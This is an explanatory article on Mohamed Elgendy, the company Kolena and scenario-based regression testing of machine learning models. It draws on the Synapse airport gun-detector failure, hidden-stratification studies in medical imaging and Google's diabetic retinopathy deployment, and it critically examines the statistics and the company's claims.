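# Mohamed Elgendy and Kolena on testing machine learning models

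## Who is Mohamed Elgendy, and what failure led to Kolena?

Mohamed Elgendy is an engineer and author who founded Kolena, a San Francisco company, in 2021 with Andrew Shi and Gordon Hart. Kolena first sold software for testing machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It later turned to AI agents that process documents. Elgendy believes engineers should test models much as they test other software, on many specific situations and before release. In *How to Prevent Costly ML Model Failures Through Rigorous Testing*, Kolena complained that most teams instead look at a few summary figures and then release the model.

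The founders trace Kolena to a single failure, when a weapon detector with excellent scores missed a gun that any person would have seen.

### Career

Elgendy studied biomedical engineering at Cairo University in the early 2000s, choosing it over computer engineering because it applied hardware and software to a specific purpose. He then spent about three years in the medical equipment business in Egypt. He told the podcast Datacast in March 2021 that the business involved plenty of sales and maintenance but little building. He moved to the United States, earned an MBA and worked as a software engineer. Around 2013 Twilio, which sells communications software to developers, hired him as an engineering manager. There he moved from infrastructure tools to machine learning, including work on a product that turned written text into structured data.

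Mohamed Elgendy worked at Amazon from 2015 to 2018, according to his profile on The Org, a business directory. He managed engineers on the Kindle and wanted to move into computer vision, the branch of machine learning that interprets images. He proposed a small team of specialists who would go between parts of the company solving problems. Such people were hard to hire, so he taught a three-month course to Amazon engineers, planning for 25 to 30 students and intending to recruit the best.

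Elgendy was considering a graduate degree in the subject in 2018 when the publisher Manning approached him, and he wrote a textbook instead. *Deep Learning for Vision Systems* teaches intermediate Python programmers image classification, object detection and image generation, using no math beyond high school algebra. It took two years to write and six months to edit, and came out in October 2020. Elgendy recalled in Cerebral Valley's *Kolena aims to redefine quality standards in ML* that Kolena's three co-founders began thinking about a testing framework while he was writing the book.

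By then he was head of engineering at Synapse Technology, a start-up that made software for airport X-ray machines. According to MIT Technology Review's *Training AI to Keep Public Spaces Safer*, Synapse added a server and a monitor to a machine the airport already owned, and the software drew boxes around suspicious parts of each image. A human screener still looked at every bag. Synapse's machines had no internet connection, so upgrades were awkward and any fault missed in the laboratory was harder to fix.

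### How engineers score a detector

Such a detector needs many images. Synapse began with six or seven X-ray machines in a warehouse, where staff scanned real guns and knives by hand until they had a few thousand images. The machines it then installed supplied millions more within six months, and 25 million by the time Elgendy left. A team marked the prohibited items in the images.

Training data are the images from which a model learns. Test data are images that the engineers hold back, with the right answers attached, to score the finished model. They keep the two separate because a model can do very well on its training images without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. Hart calls test data "vastly more important" because every decision to release a model rests on them, whereas training data are "just an implementation detail". This is about right as a description of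 how a company comes to know that a model works, but it is surely too strong as a description of how the model comes to work, since a model learns nothing from its test data.

For any one image there are four possible results, which Dalhousie University's *M12*, a course page on evaluation, lays out as a grid. The detector can flag a gun that is there (a true positive) or one that isn't (a false positive), and it can pass a harmless bag (a true negative) or pass a bag with a gun in it (a false negative). The two scores that matter for this story combine those counts differently:

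- Accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right, harmless bags included.
- Recall is the share of the guns that the model finds: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.

Accuracy and recall can differ widely. If 1,000 bags go through a scanner and ten contain guns, a detector that never raises an alarm is right about 990 bags, so its accuracy is 99% but its recall is zero. Recall alone can also mislead, because a detector that flags every bag finds every gun. Engineers therefore report recall together with some measure of false alarms, and they usually have to balance the two. The detector gives each suspicious region a score, and raising the score needed for an alarm reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more guns.

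Accuracy and recall over a whole test set are aggregate metrics, which means each sums up performance in a single number. Synapse sold its product on numbers like these. GIT Security's August 2019 notice, *AI-Powered Automated Threat Detection Platform*, gives detection rates above 99% for firearms and a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Elgendy later complained that such figures leave out the conditions. Speaking to Cerebral Valley, he asked what a team's claim of 95% accuracy means when something covers part of the object.

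### The gun in the empty bin

Hart, who was Synapse's first engineer and its head of product, gave the fuller account of the failure in *Beyond Aggregate Metrics* (2023), an Earley Information Science podcast. Synapse had installed its newest model at a US airport. The model could detect a handful of .22 bullets in a backpack full of chargers and camera equipment almost every time. The airport's security director first tested it on what he thought was the easiest case, a prop gun in the middle of an empty bin. The detector missed the gun, even though an empty bin is nearly transparent under X-ray and the screen showed almost nothing else.

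Synapse had told the director that the model had 99.5% recall for guns, a figure computed over hundreds of thousands of X-ray images of handguns. At that rate it would miss one gun in 200. The gun it missed was an easy case, although Hart points out that people naturally assume the one miss will be a hard case. Earlier versions had raised false alarms in scenes similar to the empty bin, and Synapse's work to reduce them had left the model unable to detect a gun lying there alone. Nobody noticed because nobody had scored the model separately on that situation. Hart suggests a regression test of perhaps 500 images of lone guns, which the team would run on every later version.

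Elgendy's version, in Silicon Republic's *Kolena*, involves the same gun and bin but different numbers. The model had 99% accuracy but failed during a live demonstration. The team then found that an earlier model, with 97.2% accuracy, was better at finding a gun in an empty bin and fell short in other, "less important scenarios". Elgendy concludes that the lower-scoring model was better for the customer, and that scoring the models separately for each situation would have exposed the problem "in minutes".

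| | Elgendy | Hart |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A live demonstration | A new installation at a US airport |
| Score of the model that failed | 99% accuracy | 99.5% recall for guns |
| Comparison | An older model with 97.2% accuracy did better on the empty bin | No figure for an older model |
| Cause | Not stated | A fix for false positives in similar scenes |

The two accounts are compatible, since accuracy and recall measure different things and one model could have had both scores. The cause Hart gives also helps explain Elgendy's numbers. A repair that removes false alarms makes the model right about more harmless bags, which raises accuracy even if the model misses a few more guns. This is a reconstruction, and neither founder puts it that way. The settings match less clearly. Project Geospatial's *GEOINT 2024* reports that Elgendy has elsewhere described a demonstration with the Transportation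 Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that runs airport checkpoints, and Hart's airport could well be the same occasion.

Both accounts come from founders of a company that sold a product meant to prevent such failures. They told the story some years afterwards, and neither names the airport. A Synapse executive told Defense Daily that the TSA had evaluated the system at a working airport checkpoint, and Synapse did advertise detection rates like those Hart remembers. The only evidence for the miss itself is the founders' word, though one can verify independently that such a miss is possible.

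### How a good score can hide the miss

Divide the test images that contain guns into scenarios, so that each image belongs to exactly one. Write *w* for a scenario's share of those images and *r* for the model's recall on it. Total recall is then a weighted sum:

total recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

A scenario that makes up a small share of the data hardly changes the overall score, however badly the model does on it. The numbers in the following example are invented to make the overall scores match the founders' figures. Elgendy's 97.2% was accuracy, but the example treats it as recall to keep to one metric. In this example, 500 of 100,000 gun images show a gun alone in an empty bin.

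| Scenario (invented numbers) | Images | Newer model finds | Older model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun alone in an empty bin | 500 | 0 | 495 |
| All other gun images | 99,500 | 99,500 | 96,705 |
| Total recall | 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.2% |

The newer model misses every gun that is alone in a bin, the easiest case in the set, and still scores more than two percentage points higher than the older model. Lone guns have a weight of only 0.005, so missing them all lowers the newer model's score by half a point, and finding 99% of them adds only about half a point to the older model's. If lone guns had made up more than about 2.8% of the images, with each model's recall on each scenario unchanged, the older model would have scored higher. So the ranking depends on how many images of each kind the engineers happened to collect.

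A model with 99.5% recall misses one gun image in 200, so if it missed every lone gun, lone guns made up at most one in 200 of the gun images in Synapse's test set. Yet Hart calls the lone gun an "extremely common" presentation. Either the test set had a far smaller share of such images than a checkpoint would produce, or the model missed only some of them, but Hart doesn't say which.

Elgendy concludes that the older model was better, but in the invented example it misses 2,800 guns and the newer model misses 500. Preferring the older model makes sense only if a lone gun matters much more than a gun in a crowded bag. That is far from obvious for security, since a person hiding a gun would hardly leave it by itself in a bin. It is easier to accept if the concern is whether a customer will trust the machine. Elgendy calls the other scenarios less important without saying what they were. Scores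 for each scenario would have shown Synapse the tradeoff, but someone would still have had to decide whether to accept it, or to keep the newer model and fix its detection of guns in otherwise empty bins.

Kolena's documentation later used two imaginary models to draw a general lesson from the episode. Model B has the better overall score because it does well on blurred images, which the product will seldom need. That score hides its poor results on front views, which the product needs all the time.

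### Rakuten and the founding of Kolena

The scanner manufacturer Rapiscan bought Synapse's AI platform in 2020, according to Rapiscan Systems' *Rapiscan Continues Innovation Leadership with Acquisition of Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology*. TWIML's speaker biography *Mohamed Elgendy* instead names the data analysis company Palantir as Synapse's buyer. Rapiscan may have bought the technology and Palantir the company. Elgendy had begun sketching a testing product on a whiteboard when the pandemic arrived. He put it aside to become vice president of engineering for the AI platform at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company.

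He could try the idea at Rakuten, where his team was building a platform to carry machine learning projects from start to finish, with open-source components on top of the company's own systems. The team tried several approaches to testing. He told Datacast that by the end of the year, they had found that testing well could save "up to more than 50%" of experimentation time.

His explanation is that an aggregate metric doesn't show an engineer what to do next. If recall is 94%, the model could need more data, a more complex design or more computing power, and the team has to run an experiment to test each guess. A list of the particular situations in which the model fails gives the team something to work through. This is plausible, since debugging a program from only an error count is hard for the same reason. But the figure is a founder's recollection. Elgendy doesn't give the number of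 projects, a baseline or how the team measured the time, and "up to more than" makes it unclear whether half was the typical saving or the best one.

In January 2021 he left to build Kolena with his lead engineer at Rakuten, who had followed him there from Synapse. The description fits Andrew Shi, who moved from Synapse to Rakuten Mobile and then, that same January, to Kolena, according to The Org's *Andrew Shi*. Shi became chief technology officer and Hart chief product officer. The records differ slightly. The Org lists Elgendy as starting in May, and SignalFire, an investor, lists Bruno Faviero, a Synapse cofounder, in place of Shi.

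Elgendy did not claim to have invented the method. After talking with hundreds of practitioners, he divided their teams into those satisfied with the usual metrics and those that already split their test sets into small slices, each testing one kind of behavior. He said he had used the second approach himself at Amazon, Synapse and Rakuten, though at Synapse presumably only after the missed gun. Kolena was meant to be a product for this kind of testing, which teams would use after training a model and before releasing it.

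## How does testing by scenario and by version work?

In Kolena's method, engineers sort their test data by situation, score the model separately on each, and compare every new version with the one before. Hart would begin the work before anyone builds a model.

### Terms borrowed from software

Programmers test ordinary software by running small pieces of it and checking the results. A function that adds sales tax has one right answer for every price, so a programmer can write a test that either passes or fails and rerun it after each change. Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that machine learning teams lack a clear statement of what their model can do, which makes it hard to know how much their tests cover. Kolena responded with a "model quality framework" that, Silicon Republic reported, adapts unit and regression testing to machine learning. Kolena's guide *Machine Learning Testing in 2024*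 (2024) covers most of the terms.

| Term | In ordinary software | In Kolena's method |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Checks one small piece of code | Scores the model on one test case |
| Test case | One input and its expected result | A set of data representing one scenario, such as cars at night |
| Test suite | A group of test cases that programmers run together | A group of test cases that serve one purpose |
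| Smoke test | A quick check that the program runs at all | A quick first check of the model's most critical abilities |
| Regression test | Checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked | Reruns the test case for a known failure on each new version |
| End-to-end test | Runs the whole program | Runs every model and processing step together |

Kolena's unit tests only loosely resemble those in software, because engineers run the whole model on a subset of the images instead of testing one part of the program. The result is also a rate, such as 94% recall, so someone has to decide what rate counts as a pass.

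Other people use the same words for different tests. In Microsoft's *Testing Data Science and MLOps Code*, unit tests for a model check its code rather than its accuracy, for example whether the model accepts the correct inputs and whether its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) change during training. Herbold and Haar (2022), in *Smoke testing for machine learning*, use "smoke test" for a check that basic functions run without crashing. A weapon detector could pass all of these tests and still miss the gun in the empty bin, so a team needs both kinds of test. A customer who hears that a model passed its unit tests should ask which kind they were.

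### Choosing the scenarios

Hart told Earley Information Science that he had seen too many trial projects fail because nobody had worked out which behaviors the model needed. His example is a person detector. People may be close to the camera or far away and face any direction, and camera resolution varies greatly. The team decides which of these situations matter for its product and builds a test case for each. Hart likens this to test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. He thinks machine learning needs this practice more than ordinary software does, because models are harder to control.

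The team then has to find images for each scenario. The easiest way is to use metadata, which is information about an image such as its time and location. A company that makes self-driving cars already knows when and where it made each recording and can easily add the weather, so it can quickly compare its model's results in morning light, glare, darkness, rain and snow. For a robotics company, Hart suggests dividing the data by the site where the robot works. Kolena's *Workflow* advises customers to upload all the metadata they have, partly because it helps them create test cases. An example in Kolena's *Quickstart* divides COCO, a public collection of photographs, by brightness and by the size of the box around each object.

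Metadata can't identify every scenario. A scanner might record the time and the checkpoint lane, but it won't record that a bin held only a gun. Someone has to look for such images or write a program that finds them from the labels. Kolena acknowledged that fine-grained tests typically require people to annotate "countless images" by hand, and offered its product as a way to reduce that work.

One image can belong to several test cases, such as "night" and "rain". Kolena's software runs a model once on each image and reuses the result, so adding test cases takes little computing time. Because the scenarios overlap, their shares add up to more than one, so engineers have to calculate total recall directly from the images.

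Engineers can also combine properties. Elgendy gives the example of a model's performance for male users from a particular region. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four times of day, five kinds of weather and ten locations make 200 test cases. A test set of 20,000 images would then average only 100 images per test case, and scores are less certain when a test case is small.

Kolena's *Unit Testing for Machine Learning* contrasts scenario testing with evaluation "on a fixed dataset". This overstates the difference, because a test case in Kolena's own product is a subset of a dataset. A team that divides its data more finely learns more about the situations it has already collected, but nothing about others.

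### Choosing metrics and a pass mark

Engineers also have to choose what to count when they score a model. At Synapse, Hart learned that security screeners lost all trust in a detector that raised too many false alarms without finding anything. Past a certain point, he says, the detector was "worse than useless". A model with better recall in the laboratory could therefore perform worse at a checkpoint.

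Suppose that 1,000 bags contain five prohibited items. One model finds four of them and raises eight false alarms, so one alarm in three is real. A second model finds all five but raises 40 false alarms, so one alarm in nine is real. The second model has better recall, but a screener who opens eight harmless bags for every real find may soon start to ignore its alarms.

Kolena recommends metrics that reflect the purpose of the whole product, such as "collision risk" for a robot or "expected revenue" for a shopping recommendation system. These are harder to define than recall. To measure collision risk, a team would have to decide how much worse it is to miss a person two meters away than one 50 meters away.

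Models that generate text or images are also hard to test because there is often no single right answer to compare with. Hart said in March 2023 that nobody had settled how to test them. He had seen teams get fairly good results by using a second model to check the first one's output for hate speech or sexual images. The check is only as good as the second model, so he would first measure that model on data that people had labeled.

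The team also needs a rule for turning scores into a decision. Kolena lists three options, which are setting a minimum score, weighting test cases by importance, or forbidding regressions between versions. These rules can lead to different decisions, as with the two hypothetical weapon detectors in the earlier example. The newer one misses every lone gun but nothing else, while the older one finds at least 97% of both kinds.

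- If the team requires at least 95% recall on each test case, only the older model passes.
- If it bans all regressions, the newer model can't replace the older one. But the older model couldn't replace the newer one either, because each is worse than the other at something.
- If it weights the test cases, the older model wins when lone guns count for more than about 2.8% of the score.

In the earlier example, the mix of test images set that weight. Here the team has to choose it and defend the choice.

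### Comparing two versions

Kolena illustrates the comparison with two imaginary models, A and B, and says most of Model A's failures are on "High Blur" images. It gives no scores, so this table uses invented numbers that fit that description.

| Test case | Images | Model A gets right | Model B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front View | 400 | 380 (95%) | 320 (80%) |
| High Blur | 600 | 240 (40%) | 540 (90%) |
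| All images | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 860 (86%) |

A team that read only the bottom row would release Model B. But if 90% of the images the product receives are front views and the rest are blurred, and each model keeps its score on each test case, Model A will get 89.5% of the images right and Model B 81%. Model A is more accurate whenever front views make up more than about 77% of the images.

With nine front views for every blurred image in the test set, the team could have picked Model A by its overall score, without any test cases. But engineers couldn't learn from that score that Model A needs work on blurred images, or that a customer with shaky cameras would be better off with Model B. With either method, the team has to know how the customer will use the product. Kolena assumes that blur is unimportant, but a real team would have to find out.

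TWIML's *Infrastructure for Rigorous ML Model Testing* (2022), the summary of a talk by Elgendy, argues that teams should track the cases where their models fail across versions. To do this, they need to keep the tests the same. Kolena's product does this with a "quality standard", a set of test cases and metrics that a team defines once for a dataset. According to Kolena's *Quality Standard*, a user could divide a dataset of faces by race, a category, or by age, a number. The user then picks the metrics and marks whether a higher or lower value is better. The software calculates every metric on every test case and shows the models side by side.

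A separate tab, the Debugger, lets engineers try out other test cases and metrics and plot the results without changing the team's standard. They can save a new test case to the standard once they are satisfied with it. The only reason Kolena mentions for this separation is the risk of overwriting the team's work by accident. Another good reason is that engineers who can choose test cases after seeing the scores may, even without meaning to, choose the ones that make their new model look better.

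Kolena's tutorial goes through these steps with 300 Faces In the Wild, a public set of photographs for testing whether a model can locate points on a face. The user divides the photographs by a field called "condition" and chooses average squared error as a metric, where lower is better. The user then compares RetinaFace, an open-source model, with a model that places the points at random. RetinaFace scores better on the whole dataset and on every test case. The example is fine for teaching the software, but it does little to show why the method is useful, since the overall score alone would have led to the same choice.

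Once a team has decided which tests are critical, it can run them automatically on each new model. Elgendy says engineers can then train many versions and spend their time only on those that don't get worse in critical scenarios.

### Turning failures into regression tests

No team will think of every scenario in advance, so the list has to grow as customers find faults. When a model fails in use, Hart recommends collecting a few hundred to a few thousand images of the same situation and scoring the model on them. This confirms that the fault is real and not the result of a single unlucky image. After repairing the model, the team runs the same test on every later version.

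Hart's 500 images of lone guns show why the separate score matters. In the imaginary test set of 100,000 gun images, a model that missed 50 of those 500 would lose 0.05 percentage points of total recall, which would be easy to miss, but its recall on the test case would fall to 90%. Hart offers 500 as a rough figure and doesn't derive it. The number a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect.

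The obvious fix is to train the model on more images of lone guns. Test images have to stay out of training, so the team needs one set of these images for training and another for testing.

The suite helps engineers catch old faults that return while they work on other problems. A team that fixed its model's errors on lone guns last quarter may work on knives this quarter, and without the old test it could undo that fix without noticing. Kolena compares working without such tests to whack-a-mole. It also claims that a team that adds a test case after fixing a bug has "solved the problem once and for all". That is too strong, because the test only shows whether the fault has come back. If it has, engineers will have to fix it again, possibly making something else worse.

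### Testing the whole product

A model is usually one part of a product. Other software prepares the data before the model receives it and applies rules to the model's output afterwards, and often several models work in sequence. Hart describes a system that Kolena evaluated for warning drivers about pedestrians, which had three models:

1. An object detector looked for people in each frame of video.
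2. A tracking model worked out which detections in different frames were the same person.
3. An action classifier judged whether that person was crossing the road or about to cross.

The engineers improved the object detector so that it found more people in the distance and at the edges of the frame, and it scored better on a large dataset. But when they connected the detector to the other two models, the lower-scoring version gave "much better results". With the improved version, the system did worse with the people who mattered most, those close to the vehicle who were crossing or about to cross.

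Hart doesn't explain why, but there are at least two possibilities. The new detector may have been worse at finding nearby people, with its gains on distant ones hiding the loss, as in the empty-bin case. Or it may have found nearby people just as well but produced output that the tracking model handled badly, perhaps because that model had to follow many more distant figures. The team could check by scoring the detector alone on nearby pedestrians. If it did well, the problem would be in how the models worked together, which only an end-to-end test would reveal.

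Hart still thinks most testing should be on single models, because it is easier and lets teams work independently. He also wants at least some tests of the complete system, scored on the pedestrians at risk of a collision. The case is a good illustration, but he doesn't name the customer or give any scores, so readers can't judge how large the effect was.

### Finding out why a model fails

Scores on test cases show where a model fails but not why. For image models, engineers can get a clue from a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. Synapse made these maps for its weapon detectors and found that the gun detectors relied heavily on the shape and size of the trigger.

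Synapse then tested the idea by collecting images of guns with the trigger assembly removed or hidden, and the models did much worse on them. The test was needed because a saliency map only suggests what a model depends on. The engineers added such images to the training data, and Hart says the new models handled these guns better without getting worse at anything else.

Synapse had more trouble with knives. It had a filing cabinet with thousands of them, in many shapes and sizes, and believed it had covered the subject well. The saliency maps showed that its models were recognizing fixed-blade knives largely by the partial tang, where the blade's metal extends only part of the way into the handle. Cheap knives are typically made this way, and all of Synapse's were cheap knives from overseas. The models did badly on full-tang knives, in which the metal runs the whole length of the handle.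 Hart says that despite the maps, the company discovered this weakness only in the field.

He believes Synapse would have found the fault much earlier if its test data had included full-tang knives, and this is the best support for the founders' view that test data matter more than training data. None of Synapse's existing images showed a full tang, so dividing them into more test cases would not have revealed the fault. Hart goes so far as to say that two designs that behaved the same would be equally good for the business, even if one needed a couple of training examples and the other needed tens of millions. He ignores the cost of collecting that many examples, which Synapse knew well.

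The triggers also show the limits of the argument. Tests confirmed the weakness, but new training images removed it. A team can also only test on what it has thought to collect. Synapse's thousands of knives varied in every way its staff had considered, but the staff had overlooked the tang. Elgendy conceded in Datacast's *Machine Learning Testing with Mohamed Elgendy* that a test set will never fully represent the real world.

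## What evidence supports the method, and where does the software comparison fail?

Outside researchers have shown that a good overall score can hide serious failures, which is the main premise of Kolena's method. There is much less evidence that teams using the method release better models, and most of it consists of Elgendy's own figures.

Kolena's documentation cites two papers on hidden stratification, in which a good aggregate metric hides a model's poor performance on an unlabeled subgroup. University researchers published them in 2019 and 2020, before the company existed, so neither paper tests its product.

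### What the X-ray models missed

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues looked for such subgroups in three sets of X-rays for their 2019 paper *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their clearest example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

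The radiologist then labeled each test image by whether it showed a drain, and the researchers evaluated the model on each group separately. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images with a drain and only 0.77 on images without one.

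A drain means a doctor has already found and treated the problem. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and the model did worst on those cases. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the easier group dominated the overall score. The same arithmetic applies to the gun in the empty bin, but here it is much clearer that the smaller group matters more.

A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. A third model did badly on degenerative joint disease, but the researchers thought this was unlikely to affect patients.

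The radiologist found the "no drain" pattern by looking at errors. Nobody had planned a test case for it, so the study is better evidence for scoring subgroups separately than for listing scenarios in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a list does not protect against a subgroup its author left out.

### Letting software find the subgroups

The best reply to that objection is to use software to look for subgroups that people have overlooked. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried clustering, which groups images that the model represents similarly. In the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. In another dataset, the clusters hardly differed.

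Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, went further with a method called GEORGE. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the images within each class, and then trains a second model to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst. The researchers had true subgroup labels for checking the results, but GEORGE didn't use them.

| Task | Worst subgroup, ordinary model | Worst subgroup, GEORGE | All images, ordinary model | All images, GEORGE |
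|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Blond or not blond | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Digit below 5 or not, with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |

The gain of up to 22 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract comes from a further experiment on the birds, in which the researchers changed the mix of images used to choose the final model. No task gained more than 13.4 points in the main comparison. On a fourth task, skin cancer, GEORGE produced no real improvement on the hard cases, and overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927.

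Clusters can also understate a problem. The ordinary hair-color model was right about only 40.3% of blond men, its worst subgroup, but its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%. A team that had seen only the overall accuracy of 95.7% would still have noticed a problem from the cluster result. Training with the true subgroup labels raised accuracy on the worst subgroup to 89.3%, so knowing the subgroup helps a great deal.

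More recent work suggests that the metadata hospitals already have often won't reveal where a model fails. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divided about 22,000 chest X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. They also had software sort the X-rays into 15 groups based on appearance and the model's predictions. The software consistently found groups on which the model was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% for most groups. None of the groups based on recorded attributes had accuracy that low. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that clinically important failures don't always match the metadata developers have.

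The software of Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 738 skin lesion images on which the model was 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. This result needs some care, because software that sorts images partly by the model's predictions can be expected to group many false alarms together. The skin groups matched visible features such as color, but the chest X-ray groups matched age, sex and ethnicity poorly, so someone would still have to work out what those images had in common.

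Even when a subgroup is labeled, the label may not explain why a model fails on it. The mammography study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models more often missed abnormalities where the pattern of breast tissue was distorted, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Density by itself affected false alarms but not misses. Engineers who scored each property separately could easily blame the wrong one.

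*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls scoring subgroups separately an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But clustering can only sort images that a team has collected, so it would not have found Synapse's problem with full-tang knives.

### Elgendy's customer figures

Elgendy told Cerebral Valley in 2024 that Rad AI, which applies generative AI to radiologists' diagnoses, had cut its model failures in production by 70 to 80% within a few months. He added that cutting failures by 70% would raise a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is only an illustration, and he didn't give Rad AI's actual failure rate.

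To check the claim, a reader would need to know what Rad AI counted as a failure, how many failures it found per thousand reports before and after, and whether it searched equally thoroughly both times. It would also help to know what else changed. Elgendy says Rad AI moved from earlier language software to generative AI, and a better model could have removed many failures without any new tests.

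His other example is Plus One Robotics, where one or two machine learning engineers build and test more than 20 models a week, which he credits to automated testing. This figure measures speed, and it would be more informative alongside the weekly figure from before the company used Kolena, the number of models it released, and how those models performed in use.

Kolena has also published a calculation in which poor testing costs a hypothetical company $488,000 a year. Kolena assumed that the company's whole team of five engineers would lose 20 weeks to avoidable faults and that every customer would cut its payments by 10%.

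### Would scenario tests have caught Google's failure?

Kolena's example from outside the company is a Google Health model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In Thai clinics, the model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs it received. Kolena says Google "could have caught the performance deficit in the lab" with test cases for dark and low-resolution images.

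The original field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), drew on observation and interviews with nurses at eleven clinics. It describes a conflict between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could produce. Nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had designed the model to reject poor images, and patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

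Google's researchers already knew that the model rejected many images. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had tested it on 29,943 photographs from Thailand's screening program. The model, a human grader or both judged 4,595 of them (15%) unreadable, and the researchers excluded those from the scores. They warned that the exclusion might have inflated the model's results and that developers needed to deal with it before deployment.

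In the preprint *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018), the model classified 11% of the photographs as unreadable for retinopathy and 15% as unreadable for a related swelling of the retina. The researchers had allowed for 20% unreadable images when they decided how many patients to include.

A low-light test case could have shown how often the model rejected dark photographs. But it wouldn't have told Google how many dark photographs the clinics would take, and someone would have had to decide the right answer for each image. If a photograph is too dark to read, the right answer may be to reject it. In a sample of images where the model and the human graders disagreed about readability, specialists sided with the model about 71% of the time.

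Some of the harm also came from outside the model. Slow internet connections delayed results, and patients had to make another trip each time an image was rejected. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed its procedure so that specialists would review unreadable images alongside the patient's records. This avoided unnecessary referrals without changing the model.

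Kolena is right that Google could have learned more in the laboratory, but its claim that scenario tests would have prevented the failure is too strong. An end-to-end test in a busy clinic was more likely to reveal these problems, and the field study was close to such a test. Kolena describes Google as giving the model to customers "to run in production", but Beede says the patients had agreed to take part in a medically supervised study.

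A model can do well in such clinics and still depend on how the clinics operate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 Thai patients, compared with 93.5% for specialists. They still urged health services to consider local conditions and workflows.

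### Small test cases and false alarms

A model will usually give the same answer each time it sees the same image. The uncertainty is about images that the engineers haven't collected. If a model has recall *r* on *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

The model missed five of 500 images, so its 99% recall has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Its recall on similar images could easily be 98.2% or 99.8%. Estimates from very small test cases are much less precise. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues had only 13 images of severe retinopathy from one Thai region. The model they tested had 84.6% recall on those images, with a 95% interval from 54.6% to 98.1%.

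A team needs four times as many images to halve the margin of error. It can learn more from the images it already has by comparing two versions image by image. Suppose the old version misses five of the 500 images and the new one misses 14. Their margins of error overlap, which leaves some doubt about whether the new version is worse. But suppose the new version misses ten images that the old one found, and finds only one that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least that badly on those 11 images only about 0.6% of the time.

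Running many tests also produces false alarms. Suppose a team compares two equally good versions of a model on 100 test cases, using a check that wrongly reports a regression 5% of the time. It should expect about five false alarms. If the test cases are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%, so a rule that forbids all regressions would block almost every new version. A team testing 20 such models a week, the rate Elgendy reports for Plus One Robotics, would get about 100 false alarms a week.

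The team can demand stronger evidence. If it allows each of the 100 test cases only a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But it would then ignore the ten-to-one result above, which may well be a real regression. It is usually better to keep the list of critical test cases short and to repeat any apparent regression on new images. If the team tests one model a week and gets five false alarms each time, only about one false alarm every four weeks would survive a second check at the 5% level.

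### Repairs and passing tests

A programmer can often fix one function and leave the rest of the program alone. A model uses the same weights for every image, so training it to do better in one situation can make it worse in others. When Sohoni and colleagues trained models to do better on the worst subgroup, overall performance fell on all four tasks, though on three of them the fall was small compared with the subgroup's gain.

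Ordinary software has regressions too, and regression tests are even more useful for models because a model tends to change everywhere at once. But a machine learning team may have to choose between fixing the original fault and avoiding the regression, whereas a programmer can usually fix both.

A passing test also means less for a model than for ordinary software. If a model finds every gun in 500 images, it could still miss about one in 170 on similar images, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody can test ordinary software on every input either, but a programmer who has tested a sales tax function on three prices can read the code and see that it multiplies every other price by the same rate. Nobody can read a model's millions of weights that way, so engineers rely much more on the tests.

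### Elgendy's prediction about agents

In the same 2024 interview, Elgendy told Cerebral Valley that evaluating large language models was "a short-term play", because model providers would fix the problem themselves. He expected evaluating AI agents to matter more, since agents act on information, for example by blocking access to a computer system or controlling machinery.

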